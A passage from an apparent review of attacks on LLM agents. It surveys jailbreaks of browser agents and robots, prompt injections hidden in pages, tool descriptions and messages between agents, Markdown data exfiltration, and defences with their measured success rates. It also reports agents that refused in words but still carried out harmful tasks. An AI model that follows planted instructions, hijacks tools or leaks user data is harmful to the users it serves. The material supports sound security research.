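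|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | Permission to use the agent | The agent's replies and often its actions |
| Text that a user pastes | A user willing to copy it | Nothing, unless the attack sends something back |
| A web page, email or document | Something the agent will open | Nothing, unless the attack sends something back |
| A tool description | A tool that the victim's agent can call | Calls to that tool |
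| A message from another agent | Influence over one agent in a group | Nothing, unless the attack sends something back |

The last column describes ordinary use, and many studies let the attacker see much more.

### Harmful requests to browser agents

Anyone allowed to use an agent can ask it to do something harmful. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chat models still refuse such requests when they operate a web browser. The researchers assembled 100 harmful tasks, such as opening an account under a false identity, and ran most of them on imitation websites. GPT-4o judged whether the agent attempted the task, so an attempt counted as a success even if the agent failed to finish.

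| Model | Chat, direct request | Browser agent, direct request | Browser agent, with GCG suffix | Browser agent, request rewritten by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 74% | 89% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 13% | 20% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 22% | 30% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 11% | 14% | 40% |

The last two columns include the tasks that the agent had already attempted when asked directly, because the researchers tried each attack only on the tasks it had refused. The GCG suffix worked on 15 of the 26 tasks that the GPT-4o agent had refused, but on only three of the 89 that the Claude 3 Opus agent had refused. Human rewriting worked on 24 of the GPT-4o agent's refused tasks and 29 of the Claude 3 Opus agent's.

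The comparison is unfair to GCG because Kumar and colleagues used one fixed suffix that others had built on smaller models, while people rewrote each request. They acknowledge that more computation might have produced stronger automated attacks.

Moving GPT-4o from chat to a browser raised attack success more than any jailbreak did. The researchers suspect that refusal training contains few examples of agent tasks, though they did not test this. They did test whether the greater length of an agent's prompt could be the reason, by putting about 25,000 tokens of a web page in front of the chat requests. Success rose slightly for Gemini 1.5 but for no other model. Some agents wrote a refusal and then carried out the task, so a test that looked only for refusal phrases would have counted those runs as safe.

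Other researchers have found the same gap. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them in chat. It also cites a study in which putting a model inside a coding agent raised jailbreak success by a factor of 1.6 on average.

### Jailbreaking robots

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) adapts PAIR, in which an attacker model revises a prompt after each reply, into RoboPAIR. PAIR's prompts tended to produce explanations rather than commands, and the commands often used functions the robot did not have. RoboPAIR gives the attacker model a list of the robot's functions and adds a second model that checks whether the robot could run the resulting code. The search lasts at most ten rounds.

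The researchers attacked three systems: Dolphins, an open self-driving model; the Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner; and the Go2, a commercial robot dog. They tried seven harmful actions on each system, five times each per method, so the table shows successes out of 35.

| System | Access, as the paper labels it | Direct request | Request with less context | Fixed template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
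|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | White-box | 5 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | Grey-box | 1 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | Black-box | 3 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 35 |

The labels describe how much of each system an attacker could obtain. RoboPAIR itself never uses weights or probabilities, even on Dolphins.

The "black-box" attack on the Go2 robot dog used a good deal of inside knowledge. The dog accepts only voice commands, but the researchers first got it to reveal its developer's instructions, which list 24 functions. They then used those instructions to run the search through OpenAI's API, and read the finished prompts aloud to the dog through a phone app. This was a transfer attack, though probably to the same model. The researchers were not sure which model the dog used, so they ran the search on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials with each. The voice interface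 favours methods that produce ordinary sentences, since a GCG string would be hard to read aloud.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes such attacks as needing a lot of computation and significant access to the target. Ten rounds take very little computation by this field's standards, but the point about access is fair, since PAIR succeeded only half as often on the Go2 without the function list and the code check.

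A real attacker would hardly have needed either method, because asking again with fewer details about the situation worked almost every time. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated jailbreaks are necessary for robots. They point out that a command to walk forward is harmful only if someone is standing in the way, so a model cannot judge it by the words alone.

### Text that users paste and agents read

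*Imprompter* (Fu et al., 2024) uses automated search to find prompts that make an agent misuse its tools. The search needs a model's weights, but the prompts transferred to commercial agents. One prompt made LeChat, Mistral's assistant, pick out personal information from the user's conversation and put it into a formatting command that sent it to the attacker's server. The paper reports a success rate of nearly 80% for the whole process, from reading the prompt to leaking the data.

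Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, considers the disguise the new part of this work. Sending data out through Markdown, the notation chat programs use for links and images, was already a known trick, but the search hides the prompt's purpose, so a user could paste it into a chat without knowing what it does, and an agent could read it in a document. Mistral has since restricted Markdown images in LeChat, which blocks this way of sending data out but doesn't make the model better at recognising such prompts.

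Data theft also gives the attacker feedback, because the stolen data arrives at a server they control. An attacker who wants an agent to delete a file gets no such confirmation.

An attacker may need only an account on a popular site to reach an agent that browses the web. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable* (2025) describes attacks that begin with a post on a trusted platform such as Reddit, written so that an agent will find it when searching. The post leads the agent to the attacker's site, where the attacker has placed another prompt intended to make it reveal private information or take a harmful action. The attacker can thus keep the more suspicious text off the trusted platform.

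An agent's view of a page can also differ from a person's. Many web agents receive the page's accessibility tree, a structured text version originally meant for screen readers. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) put universal strings into a page's code. The strings reached the agent through this tree and hijacked its behaviour.

### Tool descriptions

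An agent with many tools chooses among them by reading their descriptions, which the tools' developers write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it easy for anyone to publish a tool. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested changes to descriptions on ten models and found that even harmless edits could make a model use a tool more often.

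Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, developed ToolHijacker, which searches for a description that makes agents prefer the attacker's tool for a chosen kind of task, such as checking the weather. The attacker cannot query the target, see its other tools or read what users ask. They have to build a rehearsal system with a surrogate model, a made-up tool library and made-up requests. A description d then receives this score:

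score(d) = (rehearsal requests for which the surrogate chooses d) / (all rehearsal requests)

The agent chooses a tool in two steps, so the description has two parts. A retriever first shortlists the few tools whose descriptions are most similar to the request, and one part of the text is written to get the attacker's tool onto this shortlist. The language model then picks a tool from the shortlist, and the other part is written to make it pick the attacker's. Shi and colleagues built two versions of the search, one that uses the surrogates' gradients and one that uses a language model to write the text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target, the language-model version got its tool chosen 96.43% of the time on MetaTool, a collection of tool-use tasks.

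Many programs show the user a tool's description and ask for confirmation before the agent calls the tool. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) point out that ToolHijacker's descriptions contain blunt commands that users and scanners can easily notice. Their method, TSA, starts with a legitimate tool's description and has a language model rewrite it. After each attempt, the search gets feedback on whether the surrogate agent chose the attacker's tool, the legitimate tool it imitates, some other tool, or none. The search also favors descriptions with low perplexity.

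Agents chose TSA's tools 83.23% of the time on average and 92.13% of the time with GPT-5, which the search had not used. Participants in a user study could not tell TSA's tool descriptions from genuine ones.

Both studies count an attack as successful when the agent chooses the attacker's tool, and both assume the agent already has access to it. An attacker can publish a tool freely but cannot make anyone install it, so a given user's chance of being affected may be much lower than 92%.

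Unlike someone who plants a web page, a tool's owner has the advantage of seeing every call to the tool. Shi and colleagues note that a tool's description can change after the user has approved it. The owner could therefore try different descriptions on real users and count the calls, although neither study assumes this.

### Messages between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examines how an attack on one agent could spread to all the others. The hostile string has to make each agent repeat it in its next message, whatever else is in that agent's memory. This is a demanding form of universal attack. If each agent passes the string on 95% of the time, it gets through a chain of ten agents about 60% of the time. At 80% per agent, that falls to about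 11%.

The Generalizable Infectious Gradient Attack uses gradients to search for strings that spread between agents, so it needs a model's weights. In reported tests, it spread strings through large groups of agents and got past a defence that rewrites prompts, in settings where earlier methods often failed.

Readable text can spread too. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes Prompt Infection, in which one instruction hidden in a PDF, an email or a web page copies itself from agent to agent. Infected agents can divide the work, with some collecting sensitive data while another conceals the attack.

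It is less clear how well an optimised string survives in realistic groups of agents, which may summarise or reword what they receive. A research project listed by SoS-VO, an online community for security research, has built a version of GCG to test this.

The label "black-box" covers attacks with different requirements here too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, applies it to two attacks between agents. One works only if the agents debate for several rounds, and the other only if an agent has tools that can run commands.

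### What three black-box studies allow

Three methods from 2026 search for indirect prompt injections without the target's weights or output probabilities. They differ in how much the attacker knows about the user and how much of each run the attacker sees.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides the user's request from the attacker but shows the agent's actions. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reveals the request and allows hundreds of attempts. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which prepares on some models and then gets only ten attempts per case on the model under test.

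| Method | User's request | Feedback after each attempt | Attempts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterInject | Hidden | The agent's visible actions and what its tools returned | Several starting texts, each revised repeatedly |
| AutoPI | Known | Success or failure, and a transcript without hidden reasoning | Up to 601 |
| PIMiner, in preparation | Known | Every step the agent takes | 10 |
| PIMiner, in the test | Known | Success or failure, and the agent's final output | 10 |

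IterInject doesn't let the attacker see the user's request, but this restricts the attacker less than it appears to. An attacker who watches an agent search the inbox for invoices and open the banking tool can guess what the user asked for. The agent also works on the same request each time, so the attacker's search can fit the text to that request.

IterInject starts from disguises that people used in the Gray Swan AI competition. After each attempt, a program classifies the result as a success, a partial success, a detected attack or an ignored one, and adds a short explanation. A language model then revises the text. On AgentDojo, IterInject succeeded in 47.8% of cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 32.9% for the benchmark's fixed text. Against GLM-5.1, the rates were 17.5% and 11.6%. The extra attempts may account for part of these gains.

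A test on a second benchmark measured separately how much the starting texts and the revisions contributed. The target was Qwen3.5-27B, and the goal was a directly harmful action.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Goal stated plainly | 0.0% |
| With revision only | 18.3% |
| With starting disguises only | 24.2% |
| With both | 66.7% |

Feedback helped much more when the search started from something people had already found to work, just as genetic AutoDAN benefited from a hand-written jailbreak.

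IterInject also achieved five of nine goals against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was running MiniMax-M2.1 instead of Claude, so the result concerns the program around the model and does not measure Claude's own resistance.

AutoPI works from a catalogue of 132 ways to phrase an injection. One version writes a text for every entry and then revises those that fail, while another only revises a fixed starting text. Each search normally stops at its first success. The table shows the share of AgentDojo cases with at least one success against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

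| Attack | Most attempts per case | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue with revisions | 529 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, revisions of the fixed text | 601 | 68.2% |

The catalogue search ran the agent 305,400 times, or more than 300 times per case, which would be hard to hide on someone else's agent.

Persistence helped the attacker much less against Claude Haiku 5.5. The fixed text worked in four of 97 cases, and the catalogue search raised that to six. Damianakis and Psounis used Qwen3.6-35B to write every attack, so a more capable attacker model might do better.

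PIMiner stores what it learns in a library of written strategies, much like AutoDAN-Turbo. It built the library on 40 cases and four models, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker. Given ten attempts at each of 30 new AgentDojo cases, it succeeded at least once on 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 3.3% (one case) against Claude Opus 4.5. None of these three models was used to build the library. Its 40.0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence of transfer because that model was used to build the library.

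Wang and colleagues also compare PIMiner with the people in the public competition. On the competition's scenarios, PIMiner's first attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in 28.6% of cases, while about 1% of human attempts succeeded. But PIMiner started with a library built partly on the same model and on similar scenarios, and many of the human attempts were exploratory.

In *PIPETTE* (2026), the attacker has full knowledge of the agent's design and defence and can query the agent repeatedly and see every run, whereas AutoDojo's attacker sees only success counts.

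### Rehearsing on a copy

Someone who plants text in a web page usually cannot see what a stranger's agent did with it. The site's records may show that an agent visited, but not whether it ignored the text, warned its user, or began the harmful action and stopped halfway. IterInject and AutoPI use those differences to revise a failed attempt, so an attacker who cannot see them has to test the text on a copy of the agent.

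Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because the programs behind many agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, are open source. Claude Code also shows its user most of the steps it takes. An attacker can therefore install the same agent, pay for access to the same model and study every run.

But the copy lacks the victim's request, files, memory and other tools. Companies that build their own agents may also keep their instructions secret, although Robey and colleagues extracted them from a robot dog. And if the model is available only through its provider, rehearsing the attack puts the attacker's account at risk.

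A harmless invented example shows how much it can matter that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. The editor of a village library's website is announcing a talk and, as a joke, wants visitors' AI assistants to include the word "teapot" in whatever they write. The editor can hide one of two notes on the page. Note A works on 90% of requests to add the talk to a calendar and never on other requests. Note B works on 40% of all requests. If one visitor in five asks for a calendar entry and the rest ask for a summary, note A works on 18% of visits and note B on 40%.

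| What the editor knows | Choice | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One visitor's exact request, for a calendar entry, and everything the assistant does | Note A | 90% with that visitor |
| No requests, but has a copy of the assistant and guesses that 70% of visitors want a calendar entry | Note A, which scores 63% in rehearsal against 40% for note B | 18% |
| No requests, and has no copy | Either note, at random | 29% on average |

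An attacker who tests injected prompts on an exact copy of the agent can do worse than one who picks a prompt at random, if the mix of user requests in the tests differs from what the real agents receive. More tests would only make the attacker more confident in the wrong prompt. Even a bare count of successes against the real agents would eventually reveal the mistake.

A benchmark that gives the attacker the user's request measures the case in the first row. Its result could be accurate for that case and still be five times the same note's success rate on the public website.

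### How far real attackers resemble these models

Damianakis and Psounis call their assumptions "deliberately permissive". They note that a real attacker rarely knows how the victim has set up the agent and risks being caught with every failed attempt. Like Nasr and colleagues, they want to know whether any attack still works, so their success rates are not estimates of the risk in practice.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on injection attacks and found that most did not rely on automated search: 23 used manual design or simple rules, and 14 used optimisation.

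Someone who finds an injection in use often could not tell from its wording whether an automated search produced it. A string of random-looking tokens would suggest a method like GCG. But the successful texts from AutoPI's catalogue search had a median length of 31 words and those from PIMiner 112, and a person could have written many of them. Obfuscated text does not prove a search either, because people can encode a message by hand. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work which found that attackers facing a live defence used obfuscation, imitation of system formatting and social pressure far more often than collections of test attacks do. A long series of slightly different texts aimed at the same kind of agent would be better evidence of a search, but a victim who finds a single message would not see the series.

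The experiments suggest when a search is worth an attacker's effort. Against the robots, a simple rewording worked almost every time, so a search could add little. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, hundreds of attempts per case added only two successes across 97 cases. Qwen3.6-35B fell between these extremes, and repeated revision raised the success rate against it from 10.4% to 68.2% when the attacker knew the user's request and could watch the agent fail.

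## Defences and the access each takes away

Some defences give the attacker less information, as when providers stopped returning certain log-probabilities. Others take away something else that an attack needs:

| Defence | What it takes away |
|---|---|
| Perplexity filters and paraphrasing | The use of random-looking strings |
| Adversarial training | Weaknesses that known attacks exploit |
| Detectors and warnings in the prompt | Text that reads like an instruction to the agent |
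| Query limits and account bans | Tries |
| Separating untrusted data from control | The power to choose the agent's actions |

### Filtering and rewriting strange strings

GCG's strings look like noise, so a defender can try blocking text that does. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this on five small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Their filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without an adversarial string, and the filter caught nearly every GCG prompt.

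An attacker who knows about the filter can make GCG minimise two things at once:

loss = (1 − w) × L(a) + w × log(perplexity)

With w at 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed. Jain and colleagues then had the filter check each ten-token stretch separately, so that an ordinary request could not hide a strange suffix by lowering the average. Only 20% passed this version, and a larger w made the attack ineffective. They concluded that the search methods of the time were too weak to achieve both goals. Gradient AutoDAN overcame this later in 2023 by building readable text from the start.

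In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9% but left genetic AutoDAN's at 49%. The success rate of the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues also stayed the same, at 77%, probably because the long readable template around the random suffix keeps the average perplexity low.

The filter also blocks some legitimate text. In the 2023 tests, it rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked them one stretch at a time. If a filter wrongly rejected 9% of documents at random, an agent reading 20 of them would lose at least one about 85% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest using high perplexity as a reason for further checks, or as a sign of a malicious user, instead of rejecting the text.

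Paraphrasing uses another model to reword each prompt before it reaches the target. This usually destroys a random-looking suffix. With GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without a suffix. Scores on ordinary instructions fell by about 10 to 15%.

An attacker can try to get past a paraphraser by finding one string that works on the target and another that makes the paraphraser output the first. Jain and colleagues showed that the second step is feasible by making a paraphraser, Llama-2-7B-Chat, return all ten tokens of a chosen string. They needed the paraphraser's weights, which an outsider would rarely have. Readable attacks don't need the second string, because a faithful paraphrase keeps their meaning.

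### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, the developer generates new attacks at every step and teaches the model to handle them. This is practical when an attack takes a few gradient computations, but a single GCG string can take hours. Jain and colleagues instead used hand-written harmful prompts in about a fifth of the training steps, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated the same token in reply to almost everything.

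Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and found the same weakness in three that rely on training against attacks prepared in advance. One was Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, whose developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time. A search that adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded 96% of the time. The training did slow the search, which needed a median of 37 queries to reach its first success, compared with 14 against the original Llama model.

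The other two defences in this group are Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets injections. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against both, although against StruQ it only had to make the model print a fixed word. The attacker model had a description of how each defence works, and its reward depended on the probability the target gave to a chosen text, so the attack needed score access even though it produced ordinary prose.

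Snare, the defence that Du and colleagues propose, tries to mislead the search. They choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the model so that strings containing them look promising to a search but seldom work. If such a string does work, the trap tokens identify it as an attack. The researchers ran five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each:

| Outcome of 1,500 attacks on Snare | Number | Share |
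|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, prompt identified by its trap tokens | 109 | 7.3% |
| Harmful answer, prompt not identified | 15 | 1.0% |

Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 53%. The paper's headline rate of 1% excludes prompts identified by trap tokens, so it applies only if the operator checks for those tokens and blocks the answer. Snare adds almost no delay, but it lowered scores on several tests of general ability by up to about four points. GCG still failed against one defended model when the attacker knew all the trap tokens and used eight times the usual number of steps. This is encouraging, but GCG is a weak test of whether an attacker can adapt to the defence. Against PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompts, Snare lowered average success from 17% to 6%.

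OpenAI uses adversarial training for Atlas, its browser agent. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company released a newly trained model after its own tests found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI does not expect these attacks to disappear soon.

### Detectors and warnings against an attacker with the weights

A detector is a model that reads incoming text and flags or removes anything that looks like an attack. A simpler defence changes only the agent's prompt, for example by telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results, putting markers around those results, or repeating the user's request after them.

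Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on 100 injection cases. Half of the cases called for a directly harmful action and half for stealing data. The agents ran on Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the attacker had the weights of both the agent and any defending model. The researchers matched an attack to each defence:

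| Defence | Attack designed for it |
|---|---|
| Trained detector; ordinary language model asked to detect attacks | GCG that also aims for a verdict of "safe" |
| Perplexity filter | Gradient AutoDAN |
| Warning; markers; repeated request; fine-tuning on failed attacks | GCG |
| Paraphrasing | GCG with a second string aimed at the paraphraser |

To evade a detector, GCG minimises a weighted sum of its usual loss and the detector's loss, or alternates between the two losses if the agent's model and the detector split text into different tokens. The trained detector flagged 61% of the original injections on each agent, but only 1% of the optimised ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

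Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the cases. Without a defence, the hand-written injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The adaptive attacks added an optimised string that the hand-written injections lacked, so the rise on the Llama agent doesn't mean the defences made it weaker.

Zhan and colleagues also found that genetic AutoDAN was hard to adapt to agents, while gradient AutoDAN worked well. They suspect the agent's long prompt is the reason, because a genetic search would need a much longer text to have enough room for useful changes. Gradient AutoDAN rarely got the agent to produce the exact target sentence, but the agent often used similar words and then called the attacker's tool.

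These results come from tests on two small models, with an attacker who had very broad access. The researchers checked only the agent's next one or two outputs and did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

### Detectors and warnings against an attacker who rewrites

Nasr and colleagues tested detectors and warnings on larger models without using the agent's weights. In their search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the planted text based on the agent's actions and, if there is a detector, its verdict and confidence score. They used 80 AgentDojo cases and allowed up to 800 queries per case. The table's second column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack. The median in the fifth column excludes cases where the search failed.

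| Defence | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Repeated request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
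| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could catch them only by rejecting a lot more ordinary text.

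The results on GPT-5 Mini are less uniform. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues expect more runs of the search to break GPT-5 Mini too, and they report high variation between runs. They left out attack goals that Protect AI's detector made impossible, so the 81% success rate against the detector does not show that it made attacks easier.

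MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as a request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it works. The second figure is higher because the search then produced text that caused the harmful call only in the normal run.

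Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails, the text is probably hostile. The trained attacker got past this check every time and made the target do a different task with over 80% accuracy. However, the attacker's training reward included the probability of the secret word, which a real attacker would struggle to obtain.

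Detectors look much better when tested on attacks that were not designed to fool them. In Du and colleagues' comparison, two language models that check for harmful content, GuardReasoner and WildGuard, reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak methods from 53% to at most 1%. They added about 2 to 12 seconds per request. The study's adaptive attacks targeted Snare, so the 1% figure does not show how well the guards would work against an attacker who also tried to fool them.

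### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could compare the participants with their automated search in 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours people, because any participant's success counted, while the search got one run of up to 800 queries. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search therefore performed roughly as well as an individual expert, but a defence that stops one kind of search may still fail against many people attacking it.

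The share of individual attempts that succeeded was much lower. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of people's attempts worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% worked without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. These rates also depend on who took part and how many poor attempts they made, so they are only rough measures of each defence.

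### Fewer tries

Limiting queries and banning suspicious accounts do little against attacks that succeed within a few queries. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200.

AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that successful jailbreaks of frontier models came almost entirely from methods that use an attacker model to rewrite the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play worked at most 0.2% of the time, across about 50,000 attempts against each model. A query limit high enough for normal users would therefore still allow the most effective attacks.

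An account ban threatens an injection attacker only while they are testing the attack. Someone who plants text in a web page does not log in to the victim's agent, and they get another try with each visitor's agent that reads the page. The provider might recognise the text after enough visits, but the attacker isn't using an account that it could close. For jailbreaks, limits on refused requests also affect people whose harmless questions the model wrongly refuses.

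### Separating data from control

The defences above are meant to stop planted text from influencing the model. System-level defences restrict what the agent can do if the text does influence the model.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, uses two language models. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one model writes a program from the user's request before reading any outside data. The other reads the outside data and extracts information from it, but cannot call tools. CaMeL then checks each tool call against rules about where its arguments may come from.

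Suppose a user asks an agent to email the minutes of a meeting to everyone who attended. The program has three steps: find the minutes, extract the attendees' addresses and send the email. Text planted in the minutes cannot add a fourth step, because the first model, which writes the program, never reads the minutes. The text could still add a stranger's address to the list, but a strict rule would block any recipient whose address came from the minutes. That rule would also block the real attendees, unless their addresses appear in a trusted source too. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" is also difficult for this design, because the program would have to be written before the list has been read. A false statement planted in the minutes could still end up in a summary, since that requires no forbidden tool call.

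Three other designs restrict the agent more loosely. Progent derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and can update it as the agent works. DRIFT uses a language model to plan the expected steps and judge departures from them. ROPE tracks where sensitive arguments come from and blocks values supplied by untrusted content.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They do not consider these designs a complete solution, because such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

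Ma and colleagues tested these defences with AutoDojo, whose attacker learns only how often a text succeeded. The attacker knows what kinds of defence exist but not which one is in place. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases, again with six rounds of revision.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
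| Reminder to ignore instructions | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (a language model removes injections) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

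AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack because its rules forbid submitting an existing text unchanged. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure is the fairer estimate.

A detector like PIGuard can score perfectly on a fixed test and still fail. PIGuard removes sentences that look like instructions, but AutoDojo learned to write text that reads like ordinary data. AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard most often when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, in 54.2% of cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Its success rate against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE was at most 11% for every kind of request on the three main models.

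CaMeL allowed no successful attacks here, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. With GPT-5.4-mini, the drop was smaller, from 77.2% of ordinary tasks to 52.6%, but both attacks succeeded in 1.8% of cases, all of them travel tasks. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat CaMeL or ROPE if their rules are right, so the security of both defences depends on people writing good rules for each application.

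On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the looser designs no longer performed alike. A GPT-4o-mini agent completed 43.3% of ordinary tasks with ROPE, close to the 46.7% it completed without a defence, but only 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL there because it needs extensive rules for each set of tasks. AgentDyn's developers had found that an agent using CaMeL completed no tasks and that no attacks on it succeeded.

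These results favour system-level designs, with some reservations. AutoDojo and ROPE share several developers. To save money, AutoDojo ran its search against versions of Progent and DRIFT with a different helper model from the one in the final test, so an attacker who searched against the real configuration would probably do better. AutoDojo also ran each experiment only once.

### Developers' own tests

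Developers can test their own models with more access than any outsider has. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a programme that runs adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini.

Developers now publish some of these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and Digital Applied (2026) reports those for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

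| Model and setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 2.09% |
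| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 0.41% |

The results for Opus 4.6 depend far more on the setting and the number of attempts than on the safeguards. They also suggest that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would succeed within 20 attempts, yet about a fifth were still failing after 200.

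The Fable 5 figure of 0.41% is harder to interpret. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker who made 200 attempts at each scenario would average about 0.8 successes per scenario. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far more robust.

Anthropic's later results are consistent with this but lack comparable numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

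OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also vary by route, with low failure rates when the attack arrives in the chat and higher ones when it comes through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A model's score on direct attacks can therefore make it look safer than it is as an agent. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat, so readers cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

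### How strong an attacker a test should assume

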